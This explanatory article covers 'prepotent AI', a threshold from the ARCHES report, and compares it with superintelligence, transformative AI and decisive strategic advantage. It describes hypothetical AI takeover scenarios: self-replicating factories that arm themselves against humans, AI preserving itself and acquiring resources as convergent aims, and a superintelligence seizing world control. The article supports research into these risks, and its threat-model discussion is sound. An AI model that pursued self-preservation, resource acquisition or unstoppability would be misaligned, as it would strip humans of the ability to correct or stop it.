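# Prepotent AI: transformative AI that humanity could not stop, as a threshold for existential risk

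## Background: the thresholds in use before 2020 and why a new one was proposed

Prepotent AI is hypothetical AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of humans could stop or reverse. The term comes from Andrew Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a 2020 report on how technical AI research bears on human survival. ARCHES proposes prepotence as a threshold because, it argues, prepotent AI would put humanity at serious risk of extinction. It also argues that AI need not be smarter than people to be prepotent.

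No AI system has ever wiped out a species, so people who study existential risk have no record of past disasters to draw on. They need a threshold, meaning a property they could look for in advance, so that they can work out what would follow if a system had it. A threshold set too high misses systems that could do the damage sooner, while one set too low covers too much to be useful. A bad choice can also become outdated quickly. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, gives the example of US export controls in the 1990s, which covered any computer faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade, and the controls still became less effective at keeping computing power from US adversaries.

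The same review covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Before 2020, arguments about catastrophe relied on three terms in particular: superintelligence, which is defined by ability; transformative AI, defined by effects; and decisive strategic advantage, defined by power over everyone else.

### Superintelligence

The standard definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, social skills and wisdom. Such an intellect could run on a single computer, a network or cultured brain tissue, and it need not be conscious. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but he did not regard them as intellects, and they perform far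 worse than one brain in many fields, such as holding a real-time conversation.

Because of that exclusion, a threshold based on superintelligence would not cover a danger that came from thousands of programs and firms acting on one another, with no single mind among them.

The case for worrying about superintelligence starts from a comparison in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and our fate could come to depend on machines in the same way. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, summarizes the fuller argument in a few steps. A sudden jump in AI abilities produces one generally capable, goal-directed system that can dominate the rest of the world. Almost any goal would then lead to catastrophe, because gathering resources and fending off interference help with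 nearly every goal. Bostrom called this tendency instrumental convergence. The conclusion is that anyone who builds such a system without great care brings about a disaster.

Critics have disputed each step. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that slightly worse versions usually precede a new technology, which makes a sudden jump less likely. Eric Drexler proposed that advanced AI might arrive as a large set of services, each doing a limited task, rather than as one general agent. Burden and colleagues think the case for existential risk still holds, partly because other researchers have since described how disaster could happen without a sudden jump. If they are right, the case never needed some of its original premises, and a threshold that assumes those premises leaves out some of the danger.

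### Transformative AI

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, was deciding how much attention to give AI and needed to know how many people a development would affect and how deeply. Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) therefore defines transformative AI by its impact rather than by how machine minds compare with human ones. The term means, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.

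Because "comparable" leaves so much room for judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition. A technology qualifies if it fits any one of these descriptions:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- AI that could perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages.
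- AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition itself.

The first two items describe what a system could do, even though the definition was supposed to be about effects. Karnofsky concedes that neither definition strictly implies the other.

Transformative AI is still a much wider category than superintelligence. A system that could only read scientific papers, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up research enough to qualify. The category also includes AI that causes a transition whether people control that transition throughout or lose control of it soon after it begins.

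Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. In a later revision of the paper, they proposed that transformative change of any size is "practically irreversible", meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available. Their example is electricity. Getting rid of it now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life, since hospitals and trade depend on it. Transformative AI in this sense already comes close to meeting the part of prepotence that concerns stopping and reversing. Critch and Krueger instead allow that people might still be able to stop or reverse what a transformative AI has done, and they define prepotent AI as the subset where people cannot. Practical irreversibility and prepotence could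 therefore differ in a case like electricity, because people are able to shut down the world's power stations even though the consequences would be terrible.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's 2014 book also contains a threshold based on power, the decisive strategic advantage. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, paraphrases this as a lead in technology and other means large enough for complete world domination. An actor with such a lead might use it to form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems. A world is called unipolar when one actor holds dominant power and multipolar when several powerful actors coexist. Whether an AI project could get that far ahead of its rivals is disputed.

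Whether a technology gives its owner this kind of advantage depends on the circumstances. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. It also notes that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it. This makes the concept awkward as a threshold for extinction, because an actor might be able to kill everyone without being able to rule them.

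Grace points out another gap in Bostrom's threshold. All the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity without the program holding a decisive strategic advantage, because the copies work for different owners and do not act as a unit. Grace calls this the usual outcome for new technologies. A multipolar world could therefore have many extremely capable AI systems and no one past Bostrom's threshold, and the threshold would not help in judging whether its people are safe.

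### Two older warnings

The worry behind these terms is older than all of them, and Critch and Krueger quote two early statements of it. In 1951, the computer scientist Alan Turing considered what would follow if thinking machines were possible. He expected that they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

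Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a more everyday example in 1960. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum productivity, and unsalable bottles bankrupt the business before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener was concerned about machines that act so fast and so irrevocably that people lack the information to step in before the action is complete. He wrote that anyone who starts such a machine had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

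In Turing's passage, machines take over because they think better than we do. In Wiener's, the factory does not think at all, and its owner is ruined because he finds out too late. The concept of superintelligence descends from Turing's worry, while prepotence is closer to Wiener's because it emphasizes whether anyone can still intervene.

### ARCHES

Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and Krueger at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, when they wrote ARCHES. CHAI announced the report on 30 May 2020 in *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety"* (2020), and a version dated 11 June followed. Most of the report covers twenty-nine directions in AI research. For each one, Critch and Krueger ask how the work could help humanity survive and what harm it might do.

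*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* is meant for AI researchers who already had some interest in the subject, and is not meant to persuade anyone that extinction is likely. Critch explained this choice in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020). Readers can use the report whether they put the risk at 1 percent or 30 percent, and Critch did not want to divide them over the number.

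Critch and Krueger said they knew of no technical research agenda that discussed existential risk from AI at length. Critch's example in the interview is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 agenda that makes sense even to someone who finds existential risk ridiculous. Critch also complained that researchers worried about extinction had used "AI safety" as a euphemism, until some of them were saying that keeping self-driving cars on the road was not really AI safety. ARCHES uses the term "existential safety" for the larger problem.

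Critch and Krueger use "existential risk" more narrowly than most of the literature, to mean only the risk of human extinction. Bostrom's definition covers anything that would permanently and drastically curtail the potential of intelligent life originating on Earth, including futures of deep suffering and societies permanently locked into a bad system. Critch and Krueger chose the narrower definition because extinction is relatively concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad, whereas people can argue indefinitely about which futures would be as bad as extinction. Critch calls the other risks "societal-scale risks" and thinks they deserve work too.

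The narrower meaning is also vague in some cases. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post from October 2020, raises the question of whether humanity would be extinct if everyone had replaced themselves with a digital copy of their own mind. The bigger problem is that the narrower meaning excludes a future in which people survive but are permanently powerless under machines they cannot switch off. Under Bostrom's definition, that future could well be an existential catastrophe.

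Critch and Krueger also deliberately avoided starting from superintelligence. They accept that the idea simplifies some arguments, since a superintelligence seems physically possible and plausibly sufficient to threaten us. But the definition includes far more abilities than a threat requires, so they looked for "minimum viable existential risks", smaller sets of abilities that would be enough. Examples are an AI that can outdo the world's best scientists and engineers combined, one that can copy itself and use up resources before people can respond, and one that can persuade nations to give up control of what they own.

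Their other objection is to the reasoning from superintelligence to disaster. Bostrom argues that people would probably be unable to stop a superintelligence, but arguments like instrumental convergence seem to depend on the system being something close to a rational agent, with goals and the ability to choose actions to reach them. Critch and Krueger wanted conclusions that would also hold for other kinds of AI, so ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or anyone would call them agents.

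The new threshold was also easier to defend, although Critch does not present it that way. In 2020, Critch often heard AI researchers ask how anyone could worry about extinction when robots could not yet fold laundry. That is a fair reply to a forecast of machines that beat humans at practically everything. It is a much weaker reply to a threshold that a system could cross with a few abilities that don't include housework.

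Critch's web page for ARCHES describes prepotence as weaker than human-level AI, artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and CHAI's announcement adds that it is likely to come before superintelligence. "Weaker" is a little misleading, because taken strictly it would mean that every superintelligence is prepotent, and Bostrom's definition doesn't guarantee that. A superintelligence that reliably shut down on request would not be prepotent, because people could stop it. Critch seems to mean that prepotence requires fewer abilities. Even then, the claim about which comes first is a judgment call. Needing fewer abilities suggests that prepotent AI would be easier to build, but irreversibly changing the whole planet would be hard with any set of abilities.

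### Uptake since 2020

The term "prepotent AI" has not caught on widely. The October 2020 blog post welcomed it, along with "existential safety", and urged people working on existential risk to adopt more precise language. The field moved away from "superintelligence", which many researchers had come to find vague, but Burden and colleagues describe a shift toward "transformative AI", Karnofsky's term. A limited search of research preprints from January 2025 onward found none that used "prepotent AI". The search did not cover news or online forums, where the term may be more common.

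The term "decisive strategic advantage" is still in regular use. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a central claim of one doctrine, which holds that sufficiently advanced AI would yield novel weapons and other technologies that transform both attack and defense. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses both that term and "singleton" to describe a race to build the first self-improving AI and then cripple any rival close behind.

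## What prepotence means and how to test for it

Critch and Krueger call an AI system or technology prepotent "relative to humanity" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat (for now, the Earth) in a way that is "at least as impactful as humanity" and "unstoppable to humanity". An AI has to meet both the impact condition and the unstoppability condition. "Prepotent" is a rare English word meaning "very powerful". Related words in several Romance languages suggest arrogance or despotism, which Critch and Krueger did not intend.

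Prepotence is defined "relative to humanity", so whether an AI is prepotent depends partly on what the people around it are able to do. Being too heavy to lift is relative in the same way, since a village with a crane can easily move a boulder that nobody in another village can. Even a complete description of an AI, down to the last line of code, would therefore not be enough to settle whether it is prepotent.

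The definition also contains the word "would", so prepotence depends on what would happen if someone deployed the AI, which may be much less than the AI is capable of. If the owners of a superintelligence use it only to prove theorems, and the planet stays much as it was, the system does not meet the impact condition.

### The impact condition

For the impact condition, Critch and Krueger set the bar at humanity's whole transformation of the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Taken literally, this is a good deal higher than the bar for transformative AI, though they describe the two as roughly the same. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI requires a transition comparable to the agricultural *or* the industrial revolution, whereas this wording includes both, along with everything else people have done to the planet. An AI that changed this century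 as much as steam engines changed the nineteenth would be transformative but might still fall well short of the impact condition.

The bar for prepotence also keeps rising, because people keep changing the Earth. If the changes they make with the help of AI count as humanity's own, each generation of AI systems raises the bar for the next.

A bigger difficulty is that the condition has no unit of measurement. Someone could measure humanity's effect on the Earth by the land people have cleared, the gases they have put into the air, the species they have wiped out or the way they now live. An AI's impact could be large by one measure and small by another. For example, an AI that ended all paid work would change human life enormously but might barely affect the oceans. The one-sentence definition refers to humanity's "habitat", which suggests physical measures, but the note on impact refers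 to effects on "the world", which could include anything. The two wordings lead to the same answer in most of the cases that worry people, but can lead to different answers when an AI harms people directly without changing their surroundings.

The condition also applies whether the change is good or bad. Because it concerns future effects, an AI could already be prepotent before any change is visible.

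### The unstoppability condition

An AI meets the unstoppability condition if no group of people living at the time could stop or reverse its effects, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed to try.

An AI is not prepotent if any group anywhere could stop it. If six engineers hold the only working shutdown codes for a system and refuse to use them, the system is still not prepotent, because those six could stop it even though no one else on Earth could.

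In practice, the only group to check is all of humanity, because a unanimous humanity could do anything a smaller group could do by letting that group act. Critch used this version when he explained the idea to the Future of Life Institute, saying that if every human in the world decided to stop the technology, "we would fail".

Assuming that everyone agrees separates being unable to stop something from being unwilling to, though nobody expects such agreement to happen. Critch uses climate change as a comparison. He thinks people could still stop it if they all agreed to, so it is not unstoppable in this sense, however unlikely agreement is.

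Even if everyone agrees to stop a system, they may not know how, and the definition doesn't specify how much knowledge to assume. Suppose a certain string of text would crash a runaway system, but nobody has discovered it. Anyone with a keyboard could type the string, just as anyone in front of a locked safe could turn the dial to the right numbers. But we wouldn't normally say that people can open a safe unless they know the combination or have time to work it out. This everyday sense of "can" is the useful one for judging danger, because people are no safer if a way to stop a disaster exists but they don't find it in time.

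Whether an AI is prepotent depends on whether people can stop the change it causes, and switching it off may not be enough. For example, an AI could start a chemical process in the atmosphere that continues after all its servers are shut down. An AI that nobody can switch off is still not prepotent if people can contain everything it does.

#### Steering is not stopping

Critch and Krueger add that altering the change does not count as stopping it. Suppose self-building factories are spreading across the continents, and people find a way to keep them off farmland. The factories are still prepotent because they keep spreading everywhere else. Critch and Krueger accept that humanity might keep "some ability to channel or direct" the effects of a prepotent AI.

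This makes prepotence different from most of what people mean by losing control to AI. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three things that could happen to people if AI systems seized power. The systems might exercise illegitimate power over them (domination), take away their capacity to build good lives (incapacitation), or leave humanity with no influence over how civilization develops (disenfranchisement). Prepotence does not guarantee any of these in full. People who can send the factories wherever they like have lost one important option, but they may live well and still have a great deal of influence over the future.

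Whether steering a transformation counts as stopping it is a matter of degree. If people confined every factory to one desert valley, most of us would say they had stopped the transformation. Critch and Krueger don't give a rule for this, but a sensible one would be that people have stopped a change once what remains is too small to meet the impact condition.

#### What stopping may cost

The definition also sets no limit on how difficult or damaging stopping could be, so even electricity might count as stoppable. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that humanity could probably give up electricity, with great difficulty, if everyone wanted to. Yet in the same answer, Critch called this sort of entanglement with a technology a major way for AI to become prepotent.

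Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, a classification of large-scale risks from AI, compare this kind of dependence to two things. One is the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now find very hard to shut down or even regulate. It matches the unstoppability condition poorly, because the obstacle they describe is oil companies interfering with regulation, and the condition assumes that everyone agrees. Their other comparison, to some ants that feed on acacia trees, fits better. These ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else, so they are free to leave their trees but would starve if they did, and they end up protecting the trees.

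It matters whether humanity counts as "able to stop" AI if it would not survive doing so. Critch and Krueger give the example of a hospital, which can manage when one doctor stays home sick but not when all of them do on the same day. Similarly, a society might easily do without any single AI system but not survive switching them all off together.

#### Which people, and when

The definition counts only "concurrently existing" people, those alive at the same time as the technology, but it is less clear which years count. Suppose the factories run for two centuries, and people work out how to dismantle them in year 150. Nobody alive on the first day could have stopped them, but if all two centuries count, perhaps they were never prepotent, because someone alive during that time could stop them.

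Critch and Krueger write that humanity has "no further ability" to reverse or stop the impact of a prepotent AI once it is deployed, which fits the longer view. But on that view nobody could ever be certain that a system was prepotent, because someone might later find a way to stop or reverse its impact. Anyone who wants to use the concept as a warning will need a weaker standard, such as humanity having no realistic prospect of stopping the change before it does its damage.

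### A robot that sells solar panels

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch also gives the example of a robot that sells solar panels door to door, which would change the world without being prepotent. The panels are so cheap that every home and business ends up with them on the roof. The world then hardly needs fossil fuels, and states depend less on one another for energy, which changes geopolitics. Critch counts this as transformative, but the robot fails the unstoppability condition because if everyone agreed not to answer the door, it would make no more sales and the change would stop.

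The robot's persuasiveness does not matter here, because the condition assumes that the customers have already made up their minds. If people agree only after every roof has its panels, however, it is too late to refuse sales, and the test is whether they could undo what has happened. They could presumably take the panels down and reopen the old power stations, but they might never restore the old balance of power between oil exporters and everyone else. The definition does not settle how much of the old world has to come back, so it is unclear whether this would count as reversing the change.

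Two changes could be enough to make this robot prepotent: having its own panel factories and being able to build on empty land without asking anyone. Closing the door would no longer stop it, and people would have to dismantle panels and factories faster than the robot could build them. If they couldn't keep up, and the panels spread over enough of the planet, the robot would meet both conditions. It would not have become hostile and might be no smarter than before, but it would no longer need a person's approval.

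### One system or many

The definition of prepotence covers AI "technology" as well as AI systems, which in ARCHES can be groups of separate units. Speaking to the Future of Life Institute, Critch compared a system to a strawberry, since you can put one or several on your toast, and a technology to strawberry jam, which you have more or less of and which gets spread around.

Critch draws the distinction because a developer can correctly conclude that a single system is no threat to civilization and release it. Other people then copy and modify it, and soon there are many systems instead of one. He adds that these can always be treated as one big system. All the world's self-driving cars, for example, form a system that many companies built.

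A collection of AI systems can be prepotent even if none of its members is. Suppose people could use either of two powerful AIs to shut down the other. Each one is stoppable, so neither is prepotent. But if both go wrong at once, people have nothing left to use against them, and the pair may well be prepotent. Critch and Krueger hope that powerful AI systems might keep one another in check, but that arrangement could fail in this way. They also describe a war between AI systems that leaves the Earth unlivable for humans. They call the warring systems collectively prepotent, although no one set out to build such a thing.

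When systems need to be counted separately, "AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" treats units as separate if each has fast connections between its own sensors, processors and actuators but only slow connections to the others. This is a reasonable way to divide up engineering work, but it doesn't identify which systems are dangerous, because two programs that exchange very little information can still be unstoppable together. A test for prepotence would therefore have to cover combinations of systems as well as individual ones, and the number of combinations grows very quickly as systems are added.

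### Technological autonomy and other routes

The definition doesn't specify what an AI must be good at. Critch and Krueger give three examples of minimum viable existential risks, each of which might be enough for prepotence: technological autonomy, replication speed and social acumen (the power to persuade whole nations). They don't claim the list is complete. Their general reason for thinking that prepotent AI is physically possible is that humans evolved, and there is no obvious reason why evolution should have reached the limit of how well anything can control its surroundings.

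A technologically autonomous AI is one that could, on its own, outdo the world's top scientists and engineers combined. Such an AI might build other systems that are prepotent, if whatever sets its priorities directed it to, or it might become prepotent itself by expanding its work in the physical world until humans could no longer contend with it. Critch and Krueger compare humans in that situation to animals faced with human industry. A forest animal can't stop a new highway, even if the people building it have never thought about the animal.

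Critch described the physical version in more detail to the Future of Life Institute. It begins with a small factory that can make more small factories. The factory does its own science and invents new materials, which it uses to make robots that mine ore for more factories. At this stage people could presumably still bomb it. But a process that can manufacture anything can also manufacture defenses, as humans do against each other, and by the time people want it to stop, "it has nukes aimed at us". In 2020 Critch considered all of this conceptually very far off, though he thought robots that make robots might not be.

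In this story, the AI becomes unstoppable when its research ability is joined to mines, factories and weapons, so that it no longer needs anything humans could withhold. Research ability alone would not be enough, because people could ignore discoveries that the AI could only write up.

Technological autonomy is also a strange example of a modest ability, because in one respect it demands more than superintelligence does. Critch and Krueger compare the AI with all the top experts working together, while Bostrom's definition of superintelligence compares a machine with the best individual human brains. A machine could be much better than any single physicist and still be less capable than the world's physicists combined. Technological autonomy is the lower bar only in that it covers fewer fields, since the AI doesn't need social skills or general wisdom. People who expect prepotence to come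 well before superintelligence would probably have a stronger case if they relied on one of the other routes.

One of those could be dependence, which is not among the three but which Critch called a major mechanism in the interview. Dependence doesn't require the AI to have any outstanding ability, only to be useful enough for people to rearrange their lives around it.

### The nested categories

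Critch and Krueger place prepotent AI between transformative AI, a wider category, and unsurvivable AI, a narrower one. Unsurvivable AI is AI whose deployment would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive.

| Category | What its deployment would do | What people could still do afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Change the world on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution | Perhaps stop or reverse the change |
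| Prepotent AI | Change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far | Perhaps steer the change, but not stop or reverse it |
| Unsurvivable AI | Make it impossible for the human species to survive | Nothing that would prevent extinction |

A technology becomes "unsurvivable" when humanity can no longer avoid extinction, even if people live on for some time. Critch gave the Future of Life Institute the example of a technology that becomes unsurvivable in 2085, when humanity is doomed but people may not die out until later. Critch and Krueger also call some AI "extinctive", a category between prepotent and unsurvivable in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does.

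ARCHES mostly calls unsurvivable AI "misaligned prepotent AI", or MPAI. An AI is usually called aligned if it behaves in accordance with the values of some person or group. Critch told the Future of Life Institute that choosing the name had been difficult. Some people who read a draft preferred "misaligned", but he still thought "unsurvivable" was the better word. He objects that the name contains a hidden value judgment, because it puts the line between aligned and misaligned at extinction, when people disagree about what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with billions of people who want different things. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, added that some futures might be worse than extinction. Under this definition, a prepotent AI that kept humanity alive in permanent misery would not count as misaligned.

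### Deployment events

An AI can enter one of these categories when someone deploys it, or later, while it is in use. Critch and Krueger call both "deployment events" because the loss of control afterward may be much the same.

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" gives an example of an AI system that becomes prepotent after deployment. Group A deploys a powerful AI that manages the development of other machine learning systems. It is not prepotent, because it lacks some important cognitive ability. Around the same time, Group B publishes an open-source algorithm. Group A's system learns about the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Group A could have tested its system thoroughly before release without finding prepotence, and Group B's algorithm was not dangerous by itself.

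If the categories really are nested, these events can happen only in a certain order. Let *t*<sub>T</sub>, *t*<sub>P</sub> and *t*<sub>U</sub> be the first times at which a transformative, a prepotent and an unsurvivable AI is in use. Every unsurvivable AI is also prepotent, so there is a prepotent AI in use by *t*<sub>U</sub> at the latest. Every prepotent AI is also transformative, so the same reasoning applies one step earlier. This gives

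*t*<sub>T</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>P</sub> ≤ *t*<sub>U</sub>.

People can stop the change before *t*<sub>P</sub>, and between *t*<sub>P</sub> and *t*<sub>U</sub> they may be able to steer it toward a survivable outcome. But the order allows all three times to be equal, so an AI that was unsurvivable from its first day would pass them all at once, without warning.

### Is every unsurvivable AI prepotent?

The last step in that order depends on Critch and Krueger's claim that any unsurvivable AI is "automatically" prepotent, which they make in passing and don't argue for. To check it, we need to ask whether an unsurvivable AI must meet both conditions.

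If people count as able to stop an AI only when they could survive stopping it, then an unsurvivable AI must be unstoppable, because people who could stop it could save themselves. Without that condition, the claim fails when people depend on the AI. Suppose a network of AI systems produces all the food but is slowly poisoning the air and will make it unbreathable within fifty years. People could shut the network down, but they would then starve, so they die out either way. If "able to stop" means able to stop whatever the consequences, this network is unsurvivable without being prepotent. That is a good reason to include survival in the meaning of "able to stop", though Critch's remark about electricity leaves the matter open.

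The impact condition is more problematic. An AI could design and release a pathogen that kills every human but infects no other species, leaving the forests, oceans and air unchanged. That AI would clearly be unsurvivable, but it would hardly have transformed humanity's habitat, let alone by as much as ten thousand years of farming and industry have.

The pathogen is itself part of the habitat, but by any physical measure, adding one microbe to the planet is a tiny change. It makes the Earth a very different place only if the size of a change depends on what it does to people. The Earth would change enormously afterward, as fields turned back into forest and cities fell down, but this would happen because humans had gone, and it would mostly undo what they had done. The looser wording, about effects on "the world", handles the case better, since the end of the human species is surely as significant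 as anything the species has done.

Critch and Krueger may not have had such cases in mind. They list physical conditions that people need, such as oxygen, liquid water, temperature, radiation and food, and their argument is about AI that pushes one of these out of range. They also set aside the danger of people using AI to develop new bioweapons, but an AI that released a pathogen on its own would still fall within their subject.

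The simplest fix is to count human extinction as a large enough impact in every case. Prepotence would then no longer depend only on changes to the Earth, but every unsurvivable AI would meet the impact condition. Without this fix, *t*<sub>U</sub> could arrive with no prepotent AI ever in use, and people watching for a planet-wide transformation would be looking for the wrong signs.

### When one system builds another

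The definition of unsurvivable AI also relies on the phrase "bring about". In a footnote, Critch and Krueger ask whether System A has brought about unsurvivable conditions if it builds System B, and B makes the Earth unsurvivable. They leave the question open, but add that anyone who claims a system will not bring about unsurvivable conditions must answer it for the claim to be meaningful. The definition of prepotence has the same problem, because it depends on what an AI's deployment "would" lead to.

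Suppose an AI system, A, designs a successor, B, that transforms the planet and cannot be stopped. If only B counts as prepotent, the threshold is easy to avoid, because A's developer could truthfully certify that A would never transform the planet itself. If A counts too, it is hard to say which earlier causes to exclude, since the system that trained A and the people who built that system also contributed. Critch and Krueger extend this reasoning to humanity as a whole, noting that if an AI caused human extinction, one could say that human civilization had failed to pass on the goal of human survival to the things it created.

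One compromise, counting A only if the disaster would not have happened without it, works badly when several laboratories are close to the same discovery. If another laboratory would have built B a month later, then A made almost no difference, and neither did the other laboratory's system, so this rule would count neither.

Later in the report, Critch and Krueger call B a "descendant" of A, and they prefer a broad meaning for the word. B counts if A planned to create it, if someone used A as a tool to create it, or if A created it by accident. For example, an AI that searches through all possible computer programs might happen to write a prepotent one, though they admit this is unlikely. They prefer the broad meaning because the aim is to prevent disasters, and safety methods that work for a broad range of descendants will miss fewer of them. A court deciding whom to blame might reasonably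 want a narrower meaning. Critch and Krueger also don't think people could rely on recognizing a descendant when they saw one, because an AI might copy or rebuild itself in a form that nobody would recognize.

### Prepotence without any change in the AI

An AI can also become prepotent without changing, if the people around it grow weaker. Critch and Krueger raise this possibility for unsurvivable AI. Some time after an AI is deployed, a conflict between humans could destroy resources or people's ability to coordinate, leaving them unable to survive the AI even if it carries on as before. The same reasoning applies to prepotence, which also depends on what people can do. For example, a network of factories that several armies could easily have destroyed becomes unstoppable once those armies have destroyed each other.

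The decline could also be slow and caused by the AI. If machines do nearly all the work, people may lose the strength and skills they would need to manage without them. Critch and Krueger call this human enfeeblement. They mainly worry that weakened people and institutions would mishandle dangerous technologies they had inherited, but enfeeblement also matters for the unstoppability condition, because people can't take back control of a power grid if they no longer know how to run it.

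Testing an AI before its release would not catch either kind of decline, because there is nothing new in the AI to find. Critch and Krueger suggest tracking people instead, using agreed measures of attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. They note that most research on how technology affects these things is observational rather than experimental, which makes it hard to tell what the technology has caused.

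## One actor gains control of the world

In the best-known stories about AI catastrophe, one actor ends up in control of the world. The actor may be an AI or the people who own one, and either could hold a decisive strategic advantage. But if the owners can switch the AI off, it is not prepotent, because humans could still stop it.

### A superintelligent AI takes over

Bostrom's argument that an AI could take over by itself has four steps: very fast progress, a lead over every rival, goals that favor gathering resources and removing threats, and finally domination.

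The speed comes from AI that works on AI. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of Bostrom's 2014 book, Miles Brundage explains the formula behind this step. Intelligence (*I*) grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it (*O*) divided by how hard it is to improve (*R*):

d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*.

At first, human developers supply most of the effort to improve the system. Later the system may supply most of it, a change Bostrom calls the crossover. Suppose that from then on the system's effort, *O*, is proportional to its intelligence, *I*, so that *O* = *cI*. If the difficulty of improvement, *R*, stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially, because each improvement speeds up the next. But if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, so that *R* = *rI*, then *I* cancels out and intelligence grows at the constant rate *c*/*r*, without taking off.

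Nobody knows how fast *R* would rise. Brundage cites Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it improve much faster. He also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity, and that the same wall could explain why whales, whose brains are bigger than ours, are not superintelligent. Bengio has since become more worried, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists him among the leading researchers who regard an "intelligence explosion" as a credible risk.

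The second step, the lead over rivals, depends heavily on the first. According to Grace's summary of the book, the leading project in a technology has usually been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. Suppose two AI projects improve at the same exponential rate, and one starts six months after the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, or about 67 million times as capable. Nobody has a unit for this capability, so the numbers only illustrate why an ordinary head start might become overwhelming.

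The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any project could improve so much faster than the rest of the world. In his view, intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, so there is no single place to improve it. Christiano raised a related objection in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That would bring its output to about $10 trillion, which he called a modest fraction of the world's total. He thought such a jump was conceivable but unlikely, though he agreed that a very fast and surprising one could be decisive.

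Christiano's multiplier shrinks as a project's budget grows. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss a supercomputer project that could cost several hundred billion dollars. A project that spends $200 billion would need to become 50 times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion. A 50-fold increase is still enormous, but it is much easier to imagine than a 10,000-fold one.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) relies on two theses for the third step. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a highly intelligent machine might have counting grains of sand as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with many different final goals would share certain intermediate aims. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming smarter, improving technology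 and acquiring resources.

A small goal may not limit the machine much. Bostrom points out that a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to check that there really are 32, provided that checking doesn't sacrifice anything it values.

The last step is for the AI to use its advantage. Bostrom thinks an AI would be more likely to do this than a human group, partly because people tend to avoid large risks. A commenter in Grace's reading group suggested that the United States would probably refuse a gamble with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI that wanted all the resources in the reachable universe might accept.

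An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reduces the case for a takeover to three premises: a superintelligence could bring everything on Earth under its control, its goals could be almost anything, and nearly all goals call for more resources. The map leaves out the superintelligence's lead over its rivals, which the argument needs. Bostrom warns that an agent unsure whether it has powerful competitors faces strategic complications that nobody fully understands, and that these may qualify his examples of convergent aims.

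#### Where the argument needs an agent

The first two steps could happen without an AI that has its own aims. Thousands of research programs with no goals could speed up AI development, and the company running them could get far ahead of its competitors. The third and fourth steps do require such an AI, because a system without final goals has no reason to collect resources for them, and somebody has to decide to use an advantage.

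Critch and Krueger give a different argument for why a powerful AI would be dangerous. Machines already work under the ocean and on Mars, where people would die without protection. Conditions on a randomly chosen planet would almost certainly kill us, and Critch and Krueger expect the same of an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent AI. This argument applies even if the AI is not an agent, but it also has a gap, because nobody will pick an AI at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that enough care might make a prepotent AI survivable. They also have to explain why an AI would transform the whole Earth. Convergent goals are one possible explanation, so Bostrom's argument is still useful to someone who prefers prepotence as the threshold.

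#### When each threshold is crossed

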